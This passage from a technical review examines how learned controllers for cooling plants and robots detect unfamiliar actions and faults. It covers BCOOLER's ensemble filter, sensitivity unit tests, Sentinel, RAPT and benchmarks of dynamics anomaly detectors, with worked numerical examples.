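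Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F and the ten predictions for a candidate average 44.2°F. If five networks predict 43.6°F and five predict 44.8°F, the spread is 0.6°F. With α = 2, the total is 44.2 + 1.2 = 45.4°F, and the algorithm rejects the candidate even though no network predicts a violation. If five predict 44.1°F and five predict 44.3°F, the spread is 0.1°F, the total is 44.4°F, and the candidate passes.

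In the live tests, Luo and colleagues set α to 1, which would have let both candidates through:

| Spread | μ + σ (α = 1) | μ + 2σ (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1°F | 44.3, passes | 44.4, passes |
| 0.6°F | 44.8, passes | 45.4, rejected |
| 0.9°F | 45.1, rejected | 46.0, rejected |

If the spread measured the networks' error accurately and that error were normally distributed, a candidate that barely passed would break the limit 16% of the time with α = 1 and 2.3% of the time with α = 2.

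This filter checks the state-action pair before execution, but it does not reject an action merely for being unfamiliar. A candidate with a mean of 41°F and a spread of 3°F passes with α = 1 because the total is 44°F, even though the networks disagree about it five times as much as about the candidate that was rejected with α = 2. That is reasonable if the aim is to respect the temperature limit and the spread is accurate. But if the spread is too small, the filter has no separate measure of distance from the training data to use instead.

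Disagreement about energy use lowers a candidate's score but never removes the candidate. This reduces the optimizer's curse, but α = 1 is a mild penalty. In the first section's example of ten familiar and ten unfamiliar actions, the search picked an unfamiliar one more than 99% of the time with no penalty. If the spreads exactly match the size of the model's errors, α = 1 reduces this to about 79%, α = 2 to 23% and α = 3 to 2%.

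Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the measured spread would be less than half the true spread for just over 1% of candidates. In a search over 100,000 candidates, the optimizer could then choose from more than 1,000 actions whose predicted outcomes look much more certain than they are.

Exploration also has a drawback. On a day under its control, BCOOLER chooses about 14 actions (5% of 288 time steps) partly because the networks disagree about their energy use. These actions still have to pass the sensor filter. Luo and colleagues wanted them because the next day's training needed more varied data than the old controller had produced.

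### The live tests

The existing controller at each site followed fixed rules that Trane had tuned before the test. For three months at each site, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between these rules and BCOOLER. They excluded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved most in cool weather and at low load. When load and temperature were high, the equipment was already running near capacity, which probably left less room for improvement.

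BCOOLER kept within its sensor limits about as often as the fixed rules did. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, and the team then worked with Trane to change those limits.

These results don't show how much the disagreement filter contributed. Measuring that would have meant running BCOOLER with and without the filter for long enough to cover a range of weather, which Luo and colleagues judged infeasible within the test period. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before passing it on. A plant may have had few violations because the filter worked well or because BCOOLER proposed few dangerous actions.

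The networks also did not choose how many chillers to run. Hand-written rules did, because each chiller could switch on and off at most once in two hours to limit wear, and the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes. The earlier example, a proposal to run a single chiller on a hot afternoon, would therefore never have reached the ensemble.

### When all ten models make the same mistake

The fixed rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings never changed in the historical records. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a live plant has to act cautiously to avoid overheating it. Its own data therefore also vary little, and exploration is slow to fill the gaps in the records.

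When Luo and colleagues varied the action inputs to their models, they found that the predictions often depended only on the state. These models still predicted the recorded outcomes well because the settings hardly changed in the records, so ordinary measures of accuracy did not reveal the fault.

Luo and colleagues do not report the ensemble's spread for such models, so its effect on the filter is an inference. If each of the ten networks predicts from the state alone, the mean and spread of their predictions are the same for all 100,000 candidates, and the filter must accept or reject them all. In a familiar state the networks have learned to predict well, so they agree and every candidate passes, including combinations that the plant has never run. The candidates also have the same energy score, so the final choice is arbitrary.

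The same thing can happen if a setting varies but always follows the state. Let s be the cooling load and a the water flow, both in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that the water temperature rises by 3°F for each unit of load and falls by 2°F for each unit of flow. The change in temperature is then

y = 3s − 2a

The old controller always sets the flow a equal to the load s, so y = s in every record. A linear model with one weight for load and one for flow fits these records perfectly if its weights sum to 1. The correct weights (3, −2) meet this condition, but so do (1, 0), which give the flow no effect, and (0.5, 0.5), which imply that more water makes the plant warmer.

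Suppose an engineer trains ten such models from random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training reduces the error in small steps. Because load and flow are equal in every record, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random starting value. All ten models therefore end up close to (0.5, 0.5).

The optimizer then proposes a low flow at a high load, s = 2 and a = −2. The true temperature rises by 10°F, but the ten models predict a change of about zero, with a spread of about 0.28°F. A filter with α = 1 therefore adds a margin of only about 0.28°F, when the prediction error is about 10°F.

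If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.1, the spread would be about 14°F and the filter would very probably reject the proposal, even though the records are the same. In directions that the data don't constrain, the spread depends on how the engineer set up the training. Giving each model a different random sample of the records would not help, because load and flow are equal in every sample.

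A monitor based on distance from the data would reject this proposal. All the recorded points lie on the line a = s, so the residual statistic Q from the first section is 0 for each of them and 8 for the proposal. Disagreement among models and distance from the data are therefore worth using together, because distance can detect a proposal like this one even when the models agree on it through a shared error.

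Neural networks are more complicated than this example. Luo and colleagues expect the spread to be lower for pairs that are common in the data than for rare ones, and networks with different random starting weights do tend to make different predictions where there are no data. But nothing guarantees that the spread will be as large as the actual error.

Hotel cooling offers a real example of a model learning the wrong relationship. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that predicts what a cooling valve will do by looking up the seven most similar moments in a hotel's records. The hotel's old controller opened the valves when rooms were hot, so the records associated open valves with hot rooms. For some rooms, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect. For most of the room-level units, the valve had no effect in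 the simulator. Several models trained on the same records could easily have agreed on the same error.

### Sensitivity unit tests

To find models with this fault, Luo and colleagues wrote "unit tests", named after the small automatic tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code. Each test starts from a recorded moment, changes only one setting, and compares the predicted change in the outcome with the change that the engineers expect.

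The expected changes came from cooling experts and from the plant's records. In the records for hours with similar outdoor conditions, for example, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at about 800 tons. A sound model should therefore predict that switching off the second chiller reduces power use at low load and increases it at high load. Early versions of the model predicted no change in either case.

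The team collected a few dozen relationships like this one and combined them into a single score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / norm

The average covers all relationships and test points, and the norm puts changes in power, temperature and flow on a common scale. Lower scores are better. This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

In the load-and-flow example, such a test exposes the fault. Cutting the flow by half a unit at constant load should warm the water by 1°F, but the ten models predict that the water will cool by about 0.25°F. Because the expected change comes from outside the models, the test catches an error that the spread misses.

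Luo and colleagues improved their models by giving them fewer inputs. They kept 50 of the 176 available measurements and divided the network into parts so that each prediction could depend on its own selection of measurements and settings. These changes sometimes increased prediction error, which they accepted because they cared more about whether the model captured the effect of an action.

Even then, the model failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, though these pumps use a lot of power. The team suspected that this number was too closely tied to other variables in the old controller's data. They stopped training on that data and used only BCOOLER's, which was about a tenth as much. This probably helped the model separate the effects of different settings, but it also put any combination that only the old controller had used outside the training data.

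A few dozen tests cover only a fraction of the 300 possible relationships between 12 settings and 25 predictions. Engineers cannot learn how a model responds to two settings changing together by changing one at a time. If a setting never varied in the records, they also have no data for working out the expected change.

Physics can sometimes supply the missing expectation. In Chervonyi and colleagues' simulator, for example, a pump's power is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a pump that runs 10% faster should use 33% more power. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by building physical knowledge into the network's structure. It also introduces a measure of how consistently a building model responds to changed control inputs.

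All these tests examine a model before deployment, so they can't reject an individual proposal once the model is running. This pre-deployment step is more formal for the industrial controllers described in a later section.

### Sensor drift and empty candidate sets

Another source of shared error is a change in the plant after training. At one site, the temperature sensors in the chillers gave different readings from the sensor in the pipe that all the chillers feed. In some cases a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that measured 43°F in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to correct for this by setting the chiller to 47°F, so that the water would be as warm as the 45°F limit allowed.

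This correction is useful as long as the sensors stay as they are. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit. All ten networks would probably still agree on 45°F, because they learned from data with the old calibration. Luo and colleagues don't describe such a violation, but their records show a large jump in the readings when the sensors were recalibrated. Cleaning a chiller's heat exchangers also makes it more efficient immediately.

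In both cases the state and the action may look familiar even though the transition is new, so detecting the change requires a check after the action is executed, such as comparing predicted and measured temperatures. BCOOLER's networks were retrained daily, but each day adds only about 300 examples (roughly 10,000 a month) to the accumulated data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that learned cooling controllers have performed worse in practice when conditions changed.

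At some time steps, BCOOLER had the opposite problem and filtered out every candidate action. Luo and colleagues traced this to constraints that conflicted with one another. Facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so precisely, and some limits were complicated. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager. The team found more mistakes in the constraints by comparing BCOOLER's choices with those of the fixed rules, which had sometimes produced good actions that the constraints prohibited.

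When no candidate remained, BCOOLER returned control to the fixed rules, and Trane had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand. An unfamiliar state could also leave no candidates if the networks disagreed strongly about all of them. An engineer could check for this by repeating the filtering with α = 0. If candidates reappear, disagreement had removed them. If none do, the constraints or the mean predictions are the cause.

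### Later controllers

Later controllers have mostly dealt with unfamiliar actions during training, if at all. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, trained a policy to set the water flow through four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. They ranked the plant's constraints by importance. During training, the policy gets a large penalty for the most important constraint it violates, and it can earn a reward for saving energy only after meeting the hard constraints. In a two-month evaluation, it used 66 MWh, compared with 92 MWh for the existing rules, a saving of 28%. The evaluation appears to have used fitted models of the chillers rather than the real plant.

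This method penalises constraint violations, but Musgrave and colleagues describe no check for OOD actions. The penalties did not prevent all violations. When cooling demand was below about 300 kW, the policy ran chillers below their minimum load of 20% more often than the existing rules did. That minimum is 340 kW for each of the three large chillers but only 142 kW for the small one, so the small chiller alone could have met much of this demand within its limit. The small chiller also had the least data, too little for Musgrave and colleagues to fit its power curve. They took the curve from the manufacturer's specification, so the policy's energy estimates for this chiller were based on little data from the plant itself.

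In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a control policy in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. The policy was trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses fixed records instead of trial and error. It set the fan speeds and valve openings of the cooling units, at first for four of the eleven units in a room and later for all of them. Over 2,000 hours, it improved cooling efficiency by 14% to 21% with no temperature violations.

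Zhan and colleagues discourage unfamiliar actions with two penalties during training. The first is the squared difference between the policy's action and the action recorded in the same state. The second uses a pair of models, one predicting the room's next change forwards in time and the other backwards. The two predictions should cancel out, and the policy is penalized for actions where they do not. This penalty allows the policy to move away from the recorded actions if the predicted physics still looks consistent. For temperature limits, the reward subtracts a term that rises smoothly as a sensor's reading approaches and passes its threshold.

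Zhan and colleagues' main text describes no check on individual actions while the policy is running. In a state that is not in the records, there is no recorded action to compare with, and the policy's output depends on how well the training generalises. A smaller test with 22 servers shows that discouraging unfamiliar actions in training is not always enough. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, let the air in front of the servers exceed its limit, while Zhan and colleagues' policy kept it within the limit.

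*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that researchers in Singapore and China added between training a policy and using it. They run the policy on a digital twin, a simulation that they update continually with data from the plant, and experts review the result. The researchers report energy savings of up to 4.09%. The check tests the policy's predicted effects rather than its distance from past data. The twin is based partly on physical laws, so it could expose an error that all the purely data-driven models share, but the part fitted to the plant's records could repeat that error.

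*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates how much power a data centre could have saved with slightly different settings. For each alternative action, it checks whether four quantities, including the water temperature and total flow, lie between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. This is an explicit OOD check, but it treats each quantity separately. For normally distributed data, those percentiles are 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, so a load 2 standard deviations above its mean with a flow 2 below its mean would pass, even if the training data contained no such combination.

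Ali and colleagues compare a policy with past behaviour more directly. After their hotel simulator failed, they trained a new controller on recorded transitions alone. It trains each night with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between its proposed valve position and the current policy's. Before a new version replaces the old one, they measure how far its valve positions are from those of the building's original controller on days held out from training, and how often its larger departures are in the physically correct direction.

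The second comparison is necessary because the anchor moves. A policy that shifted by two percentage points every night would stay close to its predecessor but be 60 points from its starting position after a month. The distance from the original controller would reveal this drift, but it summarizes many time steps and is not used to reject single actions. While the controller runs, fixed rules limit each valve movement to 10 percentage points every five minutes, whether or not the resulting position is familiar. So far, Ali and colleagues have run the controller on 104 hotel units only in shadow mode, which records its proposals without sending them to the valves.

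## Robots: catching actions that a learned model overrates

Unlike a cooling controller, which picks values for a fixed list of settings, a robot may first have to pick a kind of action, such as lifting a box or pulling it closer with a hook. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a robot arm that makes this choice by comparing learned estimates of success. The estimates were sometimes high for actions that made no sense, such as picking up the table.

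### High values for impossible skills

The planner, which first appeared in *Text2Motion* (2023), has four skills: Pick, Place, Pull and Push. Each needs a target object and a few numbers, such as the position of the gripper. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the skill succeeds in state s with the numbers a. Each skill counts as one time step, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the networks learn directly from simulated outcomes. As in BCOOLER, problems arise only when a search evaluates the trained networks on unfamiliar state-action pairs.

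To carry out an instruction, such as putting two boxes on a rack, the planner can build a sequence one skill at a time:

1. A language model suggests five possible next skills.
2. For each suggestion, a search looks for the numbers that give the whole sequence the highest probability of success, which is the product of its Q-values. It samples 10,000 sets of numbers, keeps the best ten, samples again around their average, and does this for ten rounds. A learned model predicts the state after each skill.
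3. The planner multiplies the new skill's Q-value by a score for how well the skill suits the instruction, according to the language model. It adds the skill with the highest product to the sequence.

The training data contained a million simulated attempts at each skill, all of which made sense in the scene. The language model sometimes generated actions that did not, such as Pick(table) or placing a dish when the gripper was empty. Some of these had Q-values that were too high, so the planner chose them, and executing them led to control errors or other failures.

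Agia uses an ensemble of eight Q-functions for each skill. Before step 3, the planner discards a suggestion if the variance of its eight Q-values reaches a threshold. To set the thresholds, Agia generated 100,000 invalid state-action pairs per skill. This took less than an hour on one processor, because an invalid skill always earns a reward of 0 and needs no simulation. The variance was about ten times as high for the invalid pairs as for the training data. Agia chose thresholds of 0.10 for Pick and Pull, 0.12 for Place and 0.06 for Push, but doesn't report their detection or false-alarm rates.

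The networks must disagree a lot before the filter rejects a skill. If seven networks give Pick a value of 1 and one gives it 0, the variance is 0.109, just enough to reject it. The filter may also be unable to reject skills with very high average values. If the networks output probabilities, as their training loss suggests, the variance of values with a mean of m cannot exceed m(1 − m). At a mean of 0.95 that limit is 0.0475, below all four thresholds, so the filter could never reject a skill with such a high average, even though an invalid skill with that value is the worst kind of overestimate. Agia reports that the variance of invalid pairs was uniform across all average values, but this could not be exactly true near 1 if the values are probabilities.

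### What the filter changed

The filter checks the state-action pair and can reject a skill before the arm moves. For later skills in a sequence, the state it scores is a prediction.

Applying the filter after the search also avoids much of the selection that weakens a constraint inside a search. The search for gripper positions does not query the filter, so it cannot favor samples that the filter wrongly accepts among its 100,000. The filter checks only the best result for each of the five suggestions, so an overrated skill has a handful of chances to pass by mistake instead of thousands.

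Agia's experiments do not isolate the filter's effect on planning, because all the planners compared used the same filter. The full planner succeeded in 82% of trials on six tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. This gap mostly reflects whether a planner checked that early skills would not prevent later ones from succeeding.

The closest test used STAP, the part of the planner that searches for gripper positions, with a different uncertainty estimate called SCOD, which needs only one trained network and its training data instead of an ensemble. The robot had to pack objects onto a rack. Some objects on the table were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot's base, positions that did not occur in the skills' training. Dropping the most uncertain plans greatly improved the success rate. In another task, which required a hook to reach a block, STAP succeeded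 97% of the time without the filter and slightly less often with it. This version of the filter always drops a fixed number of plans, even if all of them are familiar, which may explain the small loss.

Other researchers later found that adding the ensemble filter to STAP made no significant difference (*Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning*, 2026). STAP works from a given sequence of skills, so it may have produced few of the invalid suggestions that the filter was designed to catch.

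### Known mistakes and unknown ones

Tuning a threshold on invalid actions makes it possible to estimate how often the filter misses them, which conformal calibration on normal data does not. If a filter missed none of 100,000 invalid pairs, its true miss rate on pairs generated in the same way would very probably be below 0.003%. That figure would not apply to a tipped-over box, because Pick(box) is then a sensible suggestion in an unfamiliar geometry, and the variance might fall anywhere between the two groups that Agia compared.

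An ensemble is least necessary for known mistakes, because anyone who can generate 100,000 invalid pairs by rule can usually turn that rule into a check. Agia's planner already keeps a list of what the gripper holds, so a line of code could reject every attempt to place an object that the gripper is not holding. The ensemble is more useful for situations that nobody listed. A fairer test would tune the threshold on one kind of novelty, such as Pick(table), and measure missed detections on another, such as tipped-over boxes.

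### When several different actions are correct

The eight Q-functions all estimate the same number, the probability of success, so if they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Disagreement among proposed actions is harder to interpret. If human demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a robot trained on their demonstrations can correctly do either. Its proposals then vary widely even though each is fine, and following their average would steer the robot into the obstacle.

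Policies that sample from such a range of actions are called generative policies. Agia worked with diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove noise in 100 steps until a plan of 16 actions remains. The robot executes the first four or eight actions, takes a new observation and samples a new plan, whose start covers the same time steps as the end of the old one.

Sentinel, a monitor that first appeared in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), uses this overlap. One of its two detectors, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), samples a batch of 32 or 256 plans at each replanning step. It then measures how far the distribution of the overlapping actions has moved since the previous step. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy,

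D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are samples from the old batch, b and b′ are samples from the new one, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they differ.

Suppose that passing on the left is −1, passing on the right is +1, and k is exp(−(difference)²). The table compares D with the plain variance of the plans:

| Old plans | New plans | Variance, old and new | D |
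|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 1 and 0 | 0.49 |
| All left | All right | 0 and 0 | 1.96 |

Variance is highest in the first row, where nothing is wrong, and zero in the last, where the robot has reversed its plan. D ranks the rows correctly. A robot that settles on one side produces a small D once, whereas one that keeps switching sides produces a D of almost 2 each time. STAC therefore adds up D over the whole run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

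Agia set this threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for a real robot. D is never negative, so the total never falls during a run and the final total is the highest. One threshold therefore covers every check made during a run, and the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs. That rate holds only for runs like those in the calibration set. Ten runs are also too few to guarantee a rate of 5%. By the ranking rule from the first section, even setting the threshold at the highest of ten totals guarantees only a rate of at most 1 in 11.

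To avoid collecting new runs, Agia tried calibrating the monitor on the demonstrations used to train the policy, but false alarms rose significantly because the policy's own runs drift away from the demonstrations. Agia also removed calibration runs that succeeded but behaved unacceptably, such as with jittery movements, because the monitor would otherwise have treated them as normal.

STAC scores a new plan before the robot executes it, so it could block that plan. But it adds each score to a running total, and the robot may collide with something before the total reaches the threshold.

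### Policies that fail consistently

Comparing successive plans cannot reliably detect when a policy consistently does the wrong thing, because the plans still agree with one another. In one of Agia's simulated tasks, for example, two robot arms had to cover an object with a cloth, and the policy tended to drop the cloth before reaching the object.

Sentinel's other detector is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The prompt instructs it to write its own questions about how the robot and objects move, answer them, and then classify the run as "ok" or "failure". Letting the model write the questions worked better than supplying them. The video was also essential, because with only the latest image the model classified every successful run of one task as a failure.

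For the cloth task, Agia used three different prompts and took a majority vote. Voting helps only if the prompts lead to different mistakes, and they may not when the same model answers all three.

The video shows what the robot has already done, so this detector can only warn after the action. Agia argues that consistent failures rarely need an immediate response, but the delay can still be too long. In a simulated task where two arms had 24 seconds to close the three lids of a box, the model's first warning came 21 seconds into the run on average. That figure excludes the time OpenAI's GPT-4o took to respond, which averaged another 14 seconds. On a live robot, the warning would probably have arrived after the time limit.

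### How many failures Sentinel caught

Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. Agia tested it by changing the size of the box and, on a real one-armed robot, by varying the starting position of a chair that the robot tried to push under a table, using positions unfamiliar to the robot. The results table shows the share of failed runs each monitor detected and the share of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm.

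| Monitor | Box: detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: detected | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the plans | 26% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Sentinel | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

The failures in the box test were mostly erratic, and STAC alone had the best overall accuracy, 96% against 91% for Sentinel, which adds a vision-language model to STAC. Adding the model caught the last 1% of failures but doubled the false alarms. It was much more useful for consistent failures in the box and cloth tasks, where STAC detected 44% and Sentinel detected 93%, while the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

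The chair results come from ten failed runs and ten successful ones. A monitor that detects only 74% of failures would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

STAC had the clearest advantage in pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position, a task with many valid solutions. It was the only monitor whose balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs, exceeded 90%. It detected 95% of failures in this task when the robot replanned after eight actions but only 61% when the robot replanned after two, because successive plans then had little time to diverge.

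Three other monitors measured how far each observation lay from those in the calibration runs. With unfamiliar boxes, they raised an alarm in every successful run. They correctly detected OOD states, but the policy still closed 41% of the boxes, and stopping the robot at each alarm would have prevented all those successes. STAC avoids most of these alarms because it checks how the policy responds to the unfamiliar state, but this means it detects erratic behaviour rather than novelty.

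Agia applied all the monitors to recorded runs, so none of them actually stopped a robot in these tests.

### A humanoid robot after simulation

Robots that learn in simulation face a different kind of novelty, because the real machine never behaves exactly like the simulated one. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for this situation, which they tested on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

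RAPT is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier time steps. It learns from simulated runs in which a trained policy performs normally. Fifty times a second, it compresses the robot's recent internal sensor readings into a short summary and uses this to reconstruct the current reading of each sensor channel, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The score of a channel with the reading o is its negative log-likelihood:

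ℓ = ½ log(2πσ²) + (o − μ)² / (2σ²)

If a reading is 0.3 from its mean, the second term is 4.5 for a steady channel with σ = 0.1 but only 0.5 for a noisy one with σ = 0.3. The same deviation therefore counts for more in a channel that normally varies little.

RAPT raises an alarm if any channel's score exceeds its maximum in the calibration data by more than five of that channel's standard deviations. It also raises one if the average over all channels exceeds its calibration maximum by more than three standard deviations. The separate thresholds matter because an average can hide a local fault. With 100 channels, for example, a jump of 50 in one channel raises the average by only 0.5. In tests of the design, using the highest channel score instead of the average improved detection more than any other choice.

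Engineers can calibrate RAPT on simulated or real runs. When calibrated on simulated data, the monitor flags differences between the simulation and the hardware. When calibrated on a few minutes of real data, it treats constant differences as normal and flags new ones. Calibrating on real data assumes that the robot was working properly at the time. While setting up the robot, Munn and colleagues used RAPT to discover that the wrist motors' control settings were too weak. If that fault had been present in a real calibration run, the resulting thresholds could have been too loose to detect it.

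Munn and colleagues simulated walking, throwing and two dances with 15 kinds of disturbance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per run, RAPT detected 72% of the disturbed runs on average, compared with 38% for the next-best monitor.

RAPT was calibrated on the real robot with three normal runs of one minute each. The test set had 15 normal runs and 63 runs with disturbances such as pushes, extra weight, delayed signals and motor failures. RAPT detected 54 of the 63. Adding a range detector, which checks each sensor channel against limits, raised this to 56. The combination gave one false alarm, during a ten-minute run. Fifteen normal runs are too few to show whether the real false-alarm rate is close to 0.5%.

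After an alarm, RAPT traces the score back through the recurrent network to find which channels contributed to it and when. A language model then picks a likely cause from 21 categories, using a summary of this evidence, the joint movements and, if available, a camera image. Munn and colleagues tested this on 16 recorded failures that had developed over time and that RAPT had detected. With an image, the first guess was correct in 12 cases, and the true cause was among the top three guesses in all 16. Without an image, the true cause was among the top three in 14. The diagnosis is for engineers to review later and plays no part in triggering the alarm.

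RAPT scores sensor readings, so it cannot block a proposed action. The version for walking also takes the previous reading and action as input and predicts the current reading, so it checks the transition. Both versions raise an alarm only after the robot has moved. RAPT can then trigger a prepared response, such as a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement. Munn and colleagues measured how often RAPT detected a disturbance, but not how much damage these responses prevented.

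## Simulated control tasks: what benchmarks of detectors measure

Like the walking version of RAPT, many detectors for learned controllers score transitions. They learn how the state should change after an action and measure how surprising the observed change is. Researchers usually test them on simulated control tasks because a simulator can repeat the same run with and without a fault.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors on six simulated control tasks. Their results show which detectors can detect a broken sensor or motor, but much less about which can detect an odd action proposed by a learned optimizer while all the equipment works, because none of the tests isolates that case.

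### Scoring a surprising change

The detector that Mittag and colleagues ended up recommending starts with a small neural network f, which they train on clean runs (runs without a fault). The network takes the state s and the action a and predicts the change in the state. Its error at time step t is

eₜ = (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)

They treat the errors on clean runs as normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a covariance matrix Σ. The surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the error:

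ℓₜ = ½ eₜᵀ Σ⁻¹ eₜ + constant

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the prediction error, plus a constant. This distance measures how unusual a proposal's result is, unlike the distance in the first section, which measured how unusual the proposal itself is.

RAPT estimates a new σ at every step, but Σ stays the same throughout a run. A moment that is always hard to predict, such as a lander touching the ground, would therefore look surprising in every normal run. To correct for this, Mittag and colleagues record 20 more clean runs and calculate the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the surprise at each time step. The calibrated score is

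zₜ = |ℓₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

If touchdown usually raises the surprise at step 300, then μ(300) is higher too, and a normal touchdown no longer stands out. The absolute value means that an unusually accurate prediction also counts as a deviation.

This calibration depends on the step number within a run. Every simulated run begins in a similar way, so step 300 tends to fall at a similar stage in each. A cooling plant that runs all year has no regular starting point from which to count steps, so an engineer would have to replace the step number with something like the hour of the day or the operating mode.

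The final score is the average of the last L values of z, and Mittag and colleagues chose L = 20. To see the effect of averaging, suppose that scale in a pipe keeps the flow 1.5 standard deviations below the model's prediction at every step. Suppose also that the random errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the engineer sets the threshold so that 5% of scores exceed it during normal operation.

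- With L = 1, only 32% of the steps after the fault exceed the threshold.
- With L = 20, more than 95% of the windows that lie wholly after the fault exceed it.

However, the averaged score reacts more slowly. Just after the fault, most of the window still holds normal values, so the average takes about five steps to reach its threshold. The single-step score is weaker, but it first exceeds its own threshold after about three steps.

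### PEDM, DEXTER and DEEDEE

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) framed the task as detecting changes in a system's dynamics. Their detector uses the errors of a recurrent network that predicts the next states from earlier ones. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested three measures of uncertainty on tasks with changed physical parameters or corrupted observations, and found that ensembles gave the best results.

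PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses an ensemble. Each network outputs a probability distribution for the next state, and PEDM draws several samples from each distribution. Its score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample, so the score is low if any network predicted the result well. BCOOLER's filter treats disagreement between networks as a warning sign, but disagreement can lower PEDM's score, because widely spread samples are more likely to include one near the actual state.

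*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) presents DEXTER, a detector that uses sensor readings but not actions. It is designed to detect unusual patterns over time, such as the systematic error that a smudge on a camera lens would cause. For each sensor, DEXTER calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. A separate isolation forest scores each sensor's statistics, and DEXTER averages the scores.

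A second version, DEXTER+C, adds the scores up over time with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Here Aₜ is DEXTER's current score and Ā is its average on normal data. STAC's running total could only grow, but this one tends to fall back towards zero on normal steps.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM and DEXTER on noise that keeps the same size but becomes correlated over time. In the simplest version, the detector's only input is the noise. PEDM scored an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, while DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 for two kinds of correlation. PEDM was much better at detecting abrupt changes. It scored 0.99, compared with 0.62 for DEXTER, when severe noise disturbed the actions of Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

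*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the mean of the window, which captures a shift in level, and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the other nine in the window, which captures a change in the signal's shape. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and it trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. But it shares DEXTER's weakness at detecting abrupt changes, and scored only 0.65 on the Reacher test where PEDM scored 0.99.

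In both papers, researchers inject the anomaly partway through a run, then calculate AUROC by comparing scores after that moment with scores before it. A detector can get a high AUROC this way without detecting the anomaly.

### Comparing step 300 with step 300

A detector that used the time step number as its score would have an AUROC of 1 on each run, because every score after the fault would be higher than every score before it. It would also have an AUROC of 1 if there were no fault.

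Real detectors have a milder form of this problem, because prediction errors often grow towards the end of a run. Mittag and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a run of 500 steps in which the fault begins after step 167. They compare the score at each step after the fault begins with the score at the same step of a clean twin, a run with the same random seed but no fault. Under this matched-time evaluation, the step-counting detector has the same scores in both runs, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

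The effect on published methods can be large. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) had earlier tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four possible engine commands. One detector measured Lyapunov divergence, or how quickly the current run moves away from similar stretches of normal runs. Its AUROC was 0.90 under the usual comparison and 0.54 under the matched-time one. PEDM's AUROC fell less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

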